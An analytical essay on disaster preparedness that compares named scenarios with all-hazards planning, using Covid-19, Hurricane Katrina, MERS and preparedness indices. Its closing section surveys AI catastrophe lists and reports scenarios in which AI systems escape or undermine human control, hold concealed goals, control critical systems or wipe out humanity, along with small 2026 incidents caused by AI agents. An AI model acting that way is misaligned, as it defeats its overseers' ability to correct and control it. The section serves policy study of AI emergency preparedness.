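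Hallett thinks a standing system for testing and tracing would clearly have been worth the money. That judgement benefits from hindsight, but we can also roughly estimate the system's value as it would have looked before the pandemic. The government's spending as a result of Covid-19 will exceed an estimated £376 billion. If the yearly chance of a pandemic that tracing could slow was 1 per cent, and a ready system would have cut that bill by 5 per cent, the system would have been worth about £190 million a year, before counting any lives saved. If the chance was 0.2 per cent, the figure falls to about £38 million. Both the 1 and the 5 per cent are guesses, so the calculation supports keeping a core of laboratories and trained tracers more clearly than keeping a full national system on standby.

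The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* include one to stop relying on single worst-case scenarios, and the government has already broadened its pandemic scenarios.

### A rehearsed hurricane

New Orleans lies partly below sea level, behind levees that can trap floodwater in the city. Emergency managers had known for years that a large, slow hurricane could drown thousands of people there. In Bengston's terms, this was a wild card in plain sight, and it is a very clear example of naming a disaster in advance. In July 2004, emergency managers rehearsed for it with an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. Hurricane Katrina struck 13 months later.

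The rehearsal took years to arrange, according to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Katrina. A near miss by Hurricane Georges in 1998 alarmed Louisiana's planners, and in August 2000 they asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for money. Most of it came in 2004, with a deadline attached. Planners normally write a plan and then test it in an exercise, but these planners had so little time that they ran the exercise first and tried to write the plan from the results.

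FEMA thought the 14 proposed topics would cost too much, and Louisiana cut six of them. One was evacuating the city before the storm, which other studies and plans had already covered. Cutting it was a defensible way to save money on a small budget, since nobody had done much work on what to do after landfall. Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, said at the hearing published as *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006) that the state had also left out the possibility that the levees would break. In the scenario, water only flowed over the top.

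More than 300 people worked through the scenario for eight days. It included flooding throughout the city, overcrowded hospitals with failing generators, and 200,000 to 300,000 people who would need evacuating after landfall. The organisers expected about 67,000 deaths. Collins thought the exercise had predicted Katrina's problems with "eerie accuracy". That is fair for the hospitals and the stranded people, but fewer than 2,000 people died in Katrina. The storm passed about 15 miles east of the city, so the death estimate may still have been reasonable for a direct hit.

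At a July 2005 follow-up workshop for *Hurricane Pam*, participants reported that they had finished planning how to distribute supplies but had done less than 10 per cent of the planning for transport, including buses and drivers. They agreed that agencies should have 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a storm. At 50 seats a bus, that fleet could carry 30,000 people at a time, so it would have needed seven to ten trips to move everyone in the scenario. The city official in charge of emergency preparedness warned that New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers.

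No level of government arranged the buses. When Katrina came, rescuers followed the draft plan and took thousands of people from the water to patches of high ground. But there was often no transport from there, and some people waited for days without food or water. Officials set up two of the three medical centres the plan called for. The Louisiana National Guard also used what it had learned from the exercise about distributing supplies, though supplies didn't reach everyone.

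Planning seems to have helped most with the tasks on which planners had made the most progress. This is better evidence than a comparison of two different storms, because the same agencies were handling the same flood. However, planners may have finished the easier parts first, and moving a quarter of a million people is harder than setting up a clinic. The president of the company that ran the exercise told the Senate that the exercise had saved lives even though it was unfinished. She was not a neutral witness, but federal officials were studying the draft plan in the last days before landfall, and one noticed that agencies had not done several of the tasks it assigned to them.

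A small funding shortfall caused some of the delay. FEMA postponed a workshop planned for September 2004 because it couldn't find $15,000 for travel, which Louisiana could have paid itself. The sum was about 1 per cent of what FEMA had committed to the project by the time Katrina struck. The next workshop took place ten months later, and the draft transport plan reached FEMA two days before landfall.

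The warning also did not reach everyone who needed it. The Senate committee's senior Democrat, Joseph Lieberman, told the hearing about a Department of Homeland Security report that a storm as strong as Katrina would probably cause severe flooding or break the levees. The White House Situation Room received the report at 1.47 a.m. on the day of landfall. Three days later, President George W. Bush said he didn't think anyone had anticipated the breach.

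### MERS and the relative nobody had named

The most encouraging case is South Korea's experience with MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease that caused a large outbreak there in 2015 but did not become a pandemic. The authorities quarantined about 17,000 people and checked travellers' temperatures at the border. Afterwards, Hallett reports, South Korea added isolation beds and rooms with ventilators and dialysis, and built a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly increase testing. When Covid-19 arrived in January 2020, the country was able to find and isolate infectious people early. Taiwan was also able to expand testing quickly because of its experience with SARS.

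MERS also gave vaccine researchers a head start. By 2017, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health and their collaborators had found that two small changes to the MERS virus's spike protein would hold the protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, which makes it a better vaccine target. After Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, the American team made the same two changes to its spike. Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech both used the altered version. Researchers in Oxford had already begun to test a MERS vaccine in people, with the same carrier virus that they later used against Covid-19.

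In both countries, preparing for one named disease helped against a related disease that nobody had named. In this case, one scenario did represent a wider class, because the two viruses are so alike. More general work also helped. The genetic technique behind the Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech vaccines had been in development for decades with many diseases in mind, and a laboratory network can test for almost anything.

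Britain had access to much of the same knowledge. In February 2016 it ran Exercise Alice, a rehearsal of a MERS outbreak that began with three patients and grew to 50 cases and 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had managed its outbreak and discussed using hotels for quarantine. The exercise ended with 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department was supposed to assign responsibility for each action but never did. Nobody finished the paper on South Korea or the work on quarantine. Local councils' national association did not learn of the exercise until 2022.

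The department acknowledged in September 2020 that a better understanding of the Asian response might have led it to start building testing systems earlier. South Korea seems to have responded differently because it had experienced a MERS outbreak, whereas British officials had only spent a day or so imagining one. Geography, public attitudes and political leadership also differed, so MERS doesn't fully explain South Korea's result.

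Day and Dennis, a marketing professor and a management consultant, describe a 2015 study in which Dennis's team warned New Zealand's government and companies that a pandemic could break their supply chains. Hardly anyone acted. Dennis thinks this was partly because a dense report couldn't hold leaders' attention, and also points out that they had never experienced a pandemic. Toyota, by contrast, lost suppliers in Japan's 2011 earthquake and tsunami, and afterwards made its suppliers keep up to six months' worth of the computer chips it needed. In the first half of 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, Toyota ran at 92 per cent of capacity while Ford and General Motors ran at 60 per cent. The stock delayed the effects of the shortage but didn't prevent them, and Toyota cut its planned output for that September by about 40 per cent.

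Experience doesn't always make people prepare. Pandemic flu was at the top of Britain's list, but the 2009 swine flu pandemic turned out to be mild. An official review found the response proportionate and effective, but warned that a more severe pandemic would probably have overwhelmed public health staff. Hallett thinks the episode gave governments a false sense of security. During Exercise Cygnus, participants tended to rely on their memories of 2009 instead of consulting the plans. Hurricane Georges, a near miss, alarmed planners in Louisiana but not the people who controlled the budget.

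### What inquiries find and what they miss

Case histories are good at showing where preparation stopped. The table below follows three listed events through the five steps from naming to rehearsal.

| Step | Pandemic influenza, UK | Coronavirus outbreak, UK | Hurricane in New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | Top risk from 2005 | Listed as a small outbreak | Known for years |
| Owner | Health department | Health department | Shared by Louisiana and FEMA |
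| Plan | 2011 strategy, never updated | No national plan found | Unfinished draft |
| Capability | Too little spare capacity in hospitals and care homes | Eight specialist beds in England for airborne diseases | Buses and drivers never arranged |
| Rehearsal | Cygnus, 2016 | Alice, 2016, with 50 cases | Pam, 2004, without a levee breach |

All three disasters were on an official list and had been rehearsed. Officials knew from the rehearsals what they lacked but failed to buy or build it. Documents and sworn testimony are strong evidence of this sequence, and no survey or laboratory experiment could provide such evidence.

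Inquiry reports on listed disasters are weak evidence on whether naming events helps in general, because inquiries usually follow failures. Suppose a government faces 100 listed events and handles 80 well and 20 badly. If it holds inquiries into 18 of the failures but only 4 of the successes, 18 of the 22 inquiries, or 82 per cent, will be about failures. Someone who reads only those reports could conclude that lists hardly ever work, even though the government handled 80 of the 100 events well.

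Britain's response to Ebola is a success that few people study. During the outbreak in West Africa from 2013 to 2016, British officials screened travellers at airports and traced the contacts of patients. The UK had three cases, and none of them infected anyone else. In her report on Covid-19, Hallett calls the response a notable success for a small outbreak, but she describes it in only a few paragraphs. Nobody has held a public inquiry into why Ebola didn't spread in Britain. An inquiry would face the prevention paradox, because with so few cases the disease might have died out without the tracing.

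A fair test would also need to include events that were on nobody's list, whether governments handled them well or badly. If governments handle unlisted events well as often as listed ones, naming isn't helping, even if they have handled many listed events well.

Investigators also know what happened, which makes earlier warnings look clearer than they were. The Inquiry examined more than 18,000 relevant documents, and Collins's committee more than 300,000 pages. A search on that scale will find an earlier warning of almost any disaster. Investigators usually don't count the equally confident warnings about events that never happened. Day and Dennis note the same bias in companies that review their own hits and misses.

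The best evidence that a disaster was foreseeable is a record made before it happened. Hallett's claim that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable stands up fairly well by this standard. In 2018 the World Health Organization put MERS and SARS together on its list of diseases in urgent need of research, and added Disease X, a placeholder for a future epidemic caused by an unknown pathogen. But experts across the Western world were telling governments that influenza was the greatest large-scale threat, and Hallett accepts that it still is. It was reasonable for officials to put influenza first, but not to make it their only pandemic scenario.

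The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the four governments publish a report on every civil emergency exercise within three months, and within six months a plan stating who will do what in response. This would improve the evidence as well as the preparation, because researchers could track the gaps found in every exercise, not just those that a later disaster drew attention to, and compare the gaps officials closed with those they left open.

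## All-hazards and capability-based planning compared with named scenarios

British officials hoped that preparing for influenza would prepare the country for any emergency. Supporters of general planning start with the tasks that any emergency creates, then add plans for influenza. Evidence on which approach works better comes from field studies of disasters, a study of Israeli hospitals and a long debate about how countries fared against Covid-19. Governments have switched between the two approaches, sometimes more than once, without waiting for researchers to settle the question.

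### The same jobs in every disaster

The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli (1994), in *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing*, argued that planning should be generic because most of the human and organisational problems don't depend on what caused the disaster. People decide whether to believe a warning and leave home in much the same way for a cyclone, a chemical spill, a tsunami or radioactive fallout. After almost any disaster, ordinary survivors do most of the early search and rescue, people with minor injuries tend to get treated first, and some hospitals overflow while others have room.

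Coordination is also a recurring problem. When a large fire broke out near Nanticoke, Canada, in 1990, researchers counted 346 organisations that went to the scene or had to pass a police checkpoint to take part. No planner could have specified in advance how each would deal with the others. Quarantelli thought planners should simply tell local officials to expect many helpers they have never met.

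Disasters differ, but he thought they should be sorted by how predictable they are, how fast they arrive, how long they last and how much they destroy, rather than by their cause. An earthquake and an explosion both usually come without warning, so they need similar preparation. Two chemical accidents may have little in common if one starts a fire and the other releases a poison.

He also thought separate plans wasted money and left gaps between the agencies that wrote them. Very detailed plans go out of date, make everything look equally important and end up ignored, a complaint similar to the one about long lists.

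Field studies are strong evidence that the same problems recur. They didn't compare towns that planned generally with towns that planned hazard by hazard, so the claim that general plans lead to better results is still an inference. Most of the research also came from rich countries.

A more serious limit for wild cards is that Quarantelli was writing about disasters and mostly set catastrophes aside. He thought that a catastrophe differs from a disaster as much as a disaster differs from an everyday emergency, and that it needs somewhat different planning. Many wild cards would be catastrophes in his sense, so citing him against planning for them goes further than he did. He also did not object to looking for new dangers, and in 1994 he was already urging planners to prepare for new kinds of disaster in computing and biotechnology.

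One of his examples also shows why the cause can matter. Firefighters learn to respond fast, but if they rush into a fire involving an unidentified chemical, they can turn a minor accident into a disaster. A good general habit is harmful in such cases unless somebody recognises the hazard in time, and the pilots in Casner's simulator struggled to recognise problems.

### Ranking the hazards first

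Bodas, Kirsch and Peleg (2020), in *Top hazards approach*, object that all-hazards planning artificially groups very different events and often prepares the public poorly. A household can store water for any emergency, but its members should go down into a shelter during a missile attack and uphill before a tsunami. Bodas and colleagues propose ranking hazards by local indicators of risk and dealing with each one differently, starting with the highest-ranked. They think this would keep much of the cost advantage of general planning. *The COVID-19 pandemic challenge to the All-Hazards Approach for disaster planning* (Peleg, Bodas and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to the pandemic.

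The two sides are closer than the names of their approaches suggest. Quarantelli allows supplements for particular hazards, and Bodas and colleagues want to keep some of the savings from shared planning. They disagree mainly about what to fund first.

Top-hazards planning depends on ranking hazards, which is easier for some places and hazards than for others. A town on a river may have a century of flood records, so planners can probably identify enough of the likelier events to make specific plans worthwhile, as in the earlier allocation example. Wild cards come low in any ranking that gives much weight to likelihood. Britain's ranking, which put influenza at the top, did not help with Covid-19.

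### Twenty-four Israeli hospitals

*Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness* (Adini, Goldberg et al., 2012) examined whether preparation for one hazard carries over to others. It scored all 24 of Israel's general hospitals on their readiness for three kinds of event: mass chemical poisonings, mass-casualty events such as bombings, and biological events such as a pandemic or a germ attack.

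After consulting 229 experts, the researchers settled on 490 measures, of which 239 applied to every kind of emergency and the rest to only one kind. The experts also rated the measures by importance, and the most important ones made up 60 per cent of the total score. Sixteen assessors from the health ministry and the military's Home Front Command read each hospital's written procedures and then visited. At least two assessors scored each item independently, and they agreed more than 95 per cent of the time.

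Hospitals that were readier for one kind of event tended to be readier for the others. The correlation was 0.55 between mass-casualty and chemical readiness, 0.54 between mass-casualty and biological, and 0.46 between chemical and biological. These correlations are moderate. A hospital in the better half for one kind of event would be in the better half for another roughly two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance. With so few hospitals, the estimates are imprecise, and the true value of the 0.46 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.7.

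Adini and colleagues then split the measures into four types of preparation. They checked how each type of preparation for one kind of event was associated with overall readiness for that event and for the other two.

| Type of preparation | Correlation with readiness for the same event | Correlation with readiness for the other events |
|---|---|---|
| Training and drills | 0.70 to 0.93 | Significant in all six comparisons, 0.44 to 0.57 |
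| Written procedures | 0.67 and 0.85; not significant for mass casualties | Significant in three of six, 0.44 to 0.58 |
| Staff knowledge | 0.65 for mass casualties; not significant for the others | Significant in three of six, 0.44 to 0.62 |
| Equipment and buildings | 0.59 and 0.75; not significant for mass casualties | Significant in one of six, 0.51 |

Training and drills carried over in every comparison, but equipment did in only one. That makes sense, since a decontamination shower is of no use to bombing victims, while calling in staff, clearing beds and sorting patients help in almost any emergency. The difference between training, drills and equipment is less sharp than the table suggests, because with so few hospitals a correlation of 0.4 would not have been statistically significant.

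Good written procedures for biological events were associated with readiness for all three kinds of event, but good procedures for mass casualties were not significantly associated with readiness for mass-casualty events. Adini and colleagues suggest that experienced staff rely less on written instructions in familiar emergencies, and that procedures matter more in unfamiliar ones. If so, written plans are most useful for the rare events that critics of lists would leave out.

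These are readiness scores, and nobody checked whether hospitals with higher scores saved more lives. Most of the drill measures don't record performance either. One is whether 70 per cent of emergency department staff took part in training for mass poisonings, and another is whether the hospital had decided who must attend biological training. A hospital that gets its staff to one course probably gets them to the others too.

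Adini and colleagues acknowledge that strong leadership or a committed management could explain the correlations without any preparation carrying over from one kind of emergency to another. Israel's health ministry had also told hospitals to use similar admission sites, staff assignments and training modules for every kind of emergency, so the policy itself would produce some correlation between the scores. The researchers do not make clear how the 239 shared measures entered the three scores. If the same measures counted towards each score, that overlap would produce part of the correlation.

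The paper nevertheless concludes that policymakers should discourage hospitals from writing a separate plan for each kind of emergency. That policy is reasonable, but the data don't establish it. An accompanying commentary, *Measuring healthcare preparedness* (Marcozzi and Lurie, 2012), also treats the correlations as showing that preparing for one disaster helps with another. Marcozzi and Lurie were American health officials whose department had just adopted a similar approach. But they described the wider evidence as scant and asked for a much shorter set of measures that had been checked against results.

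A better test would randomly assign some hospitals to practise for a chemical attack and the rest to their usual training, then put them all through an unannounced simulated bombing. This would measure how much a chemical drill helps with a bombing. The allocation example depends on that figure, and a correlation can't provide it.

### Readiness scores and Covid-19 deaths

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019, a few months before the pandemic, so countries' readiness scores could later be compared with their deaths from covid-19. The index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, compliance with international rules and exposure to political and social risks. It mostly covers general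 capacity, such as laboratories and surveillance, which would help against many diseases. The United States scored highest, at 83.5.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that up to July 2020, countries with higher scores had more reported deaths per million people, with a correlation of 0.31. Once they took account of how many people were over 65, the score no longer predicted deaths. It was also a poor predictor of how soon countries found their first case, which depended mostly on how many infected travellers were likely to arrive from China.

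Deaths by mid-2020 were a poor test of Global Health Security Index scores because the virus had hardly reached some countries, and countries with few laboratories undercount Covid-19 deaths. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed major European Union countries and the United Kingdom over time. The correlation between score and death rate was 0.52 early on, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. By then, countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

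*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* separates the causes of the early result. A preparedness score 10 points higher went with a 3 per cent higher rate of *reported* deaths 300 days after a country's first case. After correction for unrecorded deaths, the rate was 7 per cent lower, and after further adjustment for age, 10 per cent lower. Only the last figure is on the edge of statistical significance, but the direction is clear enough. Better-prepared countries looked worse partly because they recorded deaths more completely and partly because they had older populations.

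Later studies therefore used excess deaths, the number above what a country would normally expect. In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) divided excess deaths in each of 183 countries by the number of people who would have died if every age group had died of Covid-19 at the American rate. The correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before this age adjustment and −0.39 after it. After a further adjustment for income per head, each extra 5 points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79.

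The result held with excess-death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, but not with those from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. The team included staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index.

Some parts of the index were more closely associated with fewer deaths than others. In Ledesma and colleagues' data, a country's death ratio had a correlation of −0.60 with the effectiveness of its government, −0.41 with the capacity of its clinics and hospitals, and −0.23 with having a national plan for public health emergencies. The correlation with exercising response plans was −0.12, which could easily be chance. Researchers compile the index from public information, which is more likely to show that an exercise took place than what anyone did afterwards, so the result is only weak evidence against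 exercises and no evidence for them.

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) reached a similar view in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, which covered 177 countries. Preparedness scores had no meaningful association with infection or fatality rates, while greater trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections.

If the index mainly reflects how rich and well run countries are, its link with deaths should weaken when researchers compare similar countries. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using data from 59 countries. Across all 59, countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Within advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was not significant in either group in most years. The groups were small enough that a modest effect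 could have been missed, and the sample left out most poor countries because they lacked complete records. Still, the study suggests that much of the earlier result came from the difference between rich and less rich countries.

Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, report results more favorable to the index. They used the 2019 scores, which the pandemic could not have influenced, and adjusted for national income and corruption. Among countries that are not islands, a score 10 points higher was associated with about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000 people, from a baseline of 100. Among 47 islands, the score made no difference. Islands averaged 59 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 193 elsewhere.

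Boyd and colleagues attribute this to geography and border control, which they think the index should give more attention. A list of capabilities can have gaps, just as a list of hazards can. The index left out or underrated one of the measures that protected people most in 2020, and working through a scenario of a pandemic on an island might have revealed the problem.

*Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* (2023) questions whether poor predictions prove that such indices are invalid. That seems right, because a country can build laboratories and its government can still ignore their results. But whichever reanalysis is best, the index can't show whether named scenarios or general planning works better, because none of the studies recorded which countries had planned for a coronavirus by name.

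### The United States changes its mind

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government planned for domestic emergencies using 15 National Planning Scenarios. Twelve were attacks, including a nuclear explosion in a city, the release of anthrax and a cyberattack. The others were an influenza pandemic, a major earthquake and a major hurricane. Officials used the scenarios to identify the tasks an emergency would create and the capabilities the country needed to perform them. The named events thus led to general capabilities, though the choice of events made terrorism look like the main problem.

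In March 2011, President Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 8. The National Preparedness Goal that followed that autumn replaced the scenarios with 31 "core capabilities", such as public warning, mass care, and search and rescue. Marcozzi and Lurie describe this as a turn towards an all-hazards approach based on capabilities.

After the federal government dropped its common list of named events, each state wrote its own. To set targets, states and cities had to identify the threats that concerned them most, describe how each would play out locally, and then decide, for instance, how many people they needed to be able to shelter and how quickly.

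Fourteen years later, policy changed again when President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14239* on 18 March 2025. The order told officials to revise preparedness policy to "move away from an all-hazards approach" and to adopt a "risk-informed" approach for critical infrastructure such as power and water. It describes the functions through which the government organises preparedness as "overlapping and overbroad", and it gives more responsibility to states, localities and individuals. It offers no evidence that all-hazards planning had worked badly.

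The order also called for a National Risk Register within 240 days, by 13 November 2025. The register must identify and quantify natural and deliberate risks to the country's infrastructure. These figures are meant to guide intelligence agencies, federal budgets, and investment by states and companies. Officials must revise the register at least every four years.

There was no sign of a public version of the register by early December 2026. The order told officials to publish a resilience strategy but only to develop a register, so a finished one may exist unpublished. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) came out in June 2026, a year after its deadline. According to Mary Scott Nabers' *White House plan targets stronger infrastructure, disaster preparedness* (2026), a consultant's summary, the strategy moves from preparing for every possible threat to spending on the most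 significant ones.

FEMA may change further. In September 2026 its administrator, Cameron Hamilton, issued a memorandum that in effect redefined "emergency management", according to Gardner (2026) in *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*.

The case for all-hazards planning is that nobody can prepare for every possible threat, so preparing for every threat is a poor description of the approach the United States was leaving. All-hazards planning addresses how to organise a plan, whereas a risk register helps to decide which dangers deserve money. A state could easily use both, with a register to decide how much shelter it needs and one general plan for running the shelters. According to Nabers, the new strategy also defines resilience as the ability of critical systems to withstand disruption, keep operating and recover quickly, which is itself a general capability.

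Quantifying the risks will be the hard part. There are long records of hurricanes but hardly any of deliberate attacks on the grid, and an adversary can change the odds after reading the register. If budgets depend on the estimates, those with the least evidence will affect spending as much as the good ones.

### Defence planning with and without a named enemy

In the 1990s the Pentagon sized its forces to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time, with Iraq and North Korea as the models. This gave planners a clear standard, since they could estimate how many tanks the Iraqi army had and how many aircraft would be needed to stop them, but it also tied the whole force to two wars that might never happen.

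The Quadrennial Defense Review, a periodic statement of strategy, moved American defense planning to a "capabilities-based" approach in September 2001. Most of the work preceded that month's attacks. The review said that the United States could not know which country or group would threaten it decades later, but could foresee how an enemy might fight. An opponent might try to keep American forces out of a region, attack satellites or computer networks, or hide mobile missiles deep inside its territory. Planners were to build the means to defeat such methods, whoever used them.

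Paul Davis, a RAND analyst who did much to develop the method, still wanted planners to use scenarios. They would test a force against a wide range of invented wars, with different enemies, warning times and allies, and choose forces that did acceptably in most of them within a budget. The method's weakness is that without a particular opponent, it is hard to say how many missiles are enough, just as it was hard for the hospital to decide how many days of fuel to store. Almost any weapon can also be justified by some possible war.

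The January 2018 National Defense Strategy returned to naming adversaries. It made long-term competition with China and Russia the Pentagon's main priority, ahead of terrorism, and also named North Korea and Iran. By then Russia had seized Crimea, and China had built a large modern navy and bases in the South China Sea. Planners could again rank the threats with some confidence, which is when specific preparation tends to be worthwhile.

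Nobody can say which method produced better forces, because we can't observe the wars that didn't happen, and the evidence from those that did is ambiguous. Iraq had been a named adversary for more than a decade when the United States invaded it in 2003. American forces defeated its army within weeks but were badly unprepared for the insurgency that followed, much as Taleb would expect when planners predict an event without its consequences.

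### Britain's 2026 register

The British government now tries to combine the two approaches. According to its *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios. Because nobody can predict exactly how a risk will unfold, the government also prepares for "common consequences", such as disruption to essential services or harm to people's health, whatever the cause. It keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams for this purpose. The guide also presents six risks, including a pandemic, a power cut and major flooding, as examples that organisations can use to prepare for any emergency.

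This division of labour is sensible, but it closely resembles the system Katharine Hammond described to the Covid-19 Inquiry, so it still depends on officials choosing broader scenarios than they did before 2020.

Several of the new entries follow events that had already happened. The guide ties a "digital resilience failure" to the worldwide computer outage of July 2024, and an entry on cyberattacks on water supplies to reported attacks. It also uses the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal to update its entry on power cuts. Learning from other countries' disasters takes little effort and is worthwhile, but a list that grows this way will keep adding surprises just after they occur. The guide's definition of a reasonable worst case also excludes "highly unlikely extremes".

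The pandemic entry is the clearest attempt to avoid this. It describes Disease X, the unknown pathogen on the World Health Organization's list, instead of influenza. The register gives it the highest impact score and a 5 to 25 per cent likelihood over five years, or about 1 to 5.6 per cent a year. The old official estimate for an influenza pandemic, 3 per cent a year, falls within that range.

The new entry's worst case still assumes that up to half the population falls ill, as in the 2011 influenza strategy. As with the old entry, readers can mistake the chance of any pandemic for the chance of a catastrophic one. A planner who works only from the worst case may again see little use for contact tracing.

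Government planners have begun to sort possible pandemics by five routes of transmission: through the air, by touch, through food and water, through blood or sex, and by insects or other carriers. This gives them five cases to plan for instead of one, each requiring different capabilities. Mosquito nets, for example, don't help against a respiratory virus. But sorting by route alone would not have corrected the mistake Britain made before 2020, because influenza and Covid-19 both spread through the air. They differ in how much contact tracing can slow them. Quarantelli's advice to sort disasters by speed and controllability would have been more useful, and planners could apply it within each route.

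### From single pathogens to families

The World Health Organization has moved in a similar direction with its research priorities. Its 2018 list included Disease X to acknowledge that an unknown pathogen could cause an epidemic, but, like "all other problems" on a fault tree, the entry gave laboratories nothing to work on.

In 2024 the organisation published a new framework. More than 200 scientists had reviewed 28 families of viruses and one group of bacteria, together containing 1,652 pathogens. They judged which families were most likely to cause a pandemic and chose representatives from them, known as prototype pathogens. Researchers are to study a prototype closely enough to learn how the immune system recognises it and what kind of vaccine works, so that they can adapt the result if a relative emerges, including one that nobody has named yet.

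The best evidence for this strategy is the MERS research that gave Covid-19 vaccine designers a head start. It is a single success, and coronaviruses may be an easy case. Knowing a virus family well has limits, since scientists know influenza extremely well and still have to update the vaccine almost every year. The strategy also depends on the next pandemic coming from a family that somebody chose to study, though 29 groups are much easier to cover than 1,652 pathogens.

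Planning by virus family also helps with some kinds of preparation more than others. The viruses that cause SARS and Covid-19 are close relatives, and a vaccine designer can treat them alike. But people with SARS mostly passed it on after they fell ill, so isolating the sick worked well, whereas people with Covid-19 often passed it on before they had symptoms. A health department that had based its tracing and quarantine plans on SARS would have isolated many Covid-19 patients too late.

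## Lists of AI catastrophe scenarios and readiness for AI emergencies

Planners can study a known virus to prepare for its relatives, but they have no large AI emergency to study. People have still listed possible ones for years. In 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, caused a series of small incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government laboratory. They make it possible to compare what the lists had named with what companies and governments were able to do when the incidents occurred.

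### Four kinds of list

The longest lists are catalogues such as the MIT AI Risk Repository, which researchers at MIT compile from frameworks published by others. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports more than 1,700 entries, up from about 770 in August 2024, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's index lists no later version. The committee imagined earlier would have about four seconds for each entry in its two-hour meeting.

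The total overstates the number of different dangers because some entries overlap. For example, two of the nine frameworks that the researchers added in December 2025 list AI loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is hard or impossible. One of them lists both a sudden and a gradual version. Sorting the entries into 24 subdomains makes the overlap easier to handle.

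The argument for such a long catalogue resembles the lesson of the fault-tree experiments. In 2024 MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough single framework left out about 30 per cent of the risks found across all of them. Someone who relied on one framework would have had little reason to think of the rest. But the catalogue doesn't assign tasks to anyone. Other organisations have to do that, and the MIT AI Risk Repository mentions some that have used it to build sets of controls and to classify real incidents.

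The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists only four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a developer estimates how likely and how severe each risk is for its model. If it decides the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and reassesses until the risk is acceptable. Developers must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

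The code is a voluntary way to meet legal duties under the EU's AI Act, according to a statement by the code's chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The law firm BCLP notes that the code also suggests clear responsibilities for overseeing these risks, with senior managers involved where appropriate. So, unlike the catalogue, the short list comes with someone responsible for it and a required document.

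Narrative scenarios are a third kind. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published in April 2025. It narrates rapid AI progress month by month and then splits into two endings. In one, AI systems wipe out humanity. Governments also write such scenarios. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes five for 2030 from the Government Office for Science. In the mildest, AI progress is slow and disruption is limited. In the most extreme, AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, have concealed goals and control critical systems.

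The British scenarios come with instructions for departments to work out how they would meet their objectives in each future, what they would measure to know it was approaching, and where their current plans would fail. Departments are then meant to look for changes that help in several scenarios. Experts in the American transport workshops used scenarios in much the same way, and they did revise their recommendations. The British exercise is about policy over several years, though, and a department could complete it without deciding who would take calls in an emergency.

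The last kind is the government register, and Britain's treatment of AI shows that it matters which register a risk is listed in. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis didn't say yes or no, but said that the national register refers to AI as a chronic risk and that the science department's separate AI risk register includes loss of control.

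A chronic risk is a medium- or long-term challenge, such as an ageing population, and an acute risk is an emergency. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the upper house, distinguishes two ways people could lose control of AI. In the passive route, people gradually stop supervising AI systems because the decisions are too fast or complex to check, or because competitors are automating too. In the active route, an AI system undermines human control. The passive route would probably look like a chronic risk for years, which is one reason to treat AI as chronic, but the active route could need a response within hours. Planners who see AI only as a long-term challenge have no worst case from which to work out what that response requires.

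The science department does have a body responsible for the risk, the Central AI Risk Function, which it set up in 2023. But when asked separately what mechanisms coordinate preparedness for loss of control across government, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan named none. His answer, also on Parallel Parliament, described research at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's AI testing laboratory, and a fund of up to £27 million for work on making AI systems follow human goals. Research may prevent an emergency, but it doesn't give departments a plan for responding to one. The government may have unpublished plans, so his answer is only weak evidence that it has none.

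### Proposals, indicators and exercises

The British government had already paid for advice on this from the research organisation RAND. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found gaps in each of the three stages of response it examined.

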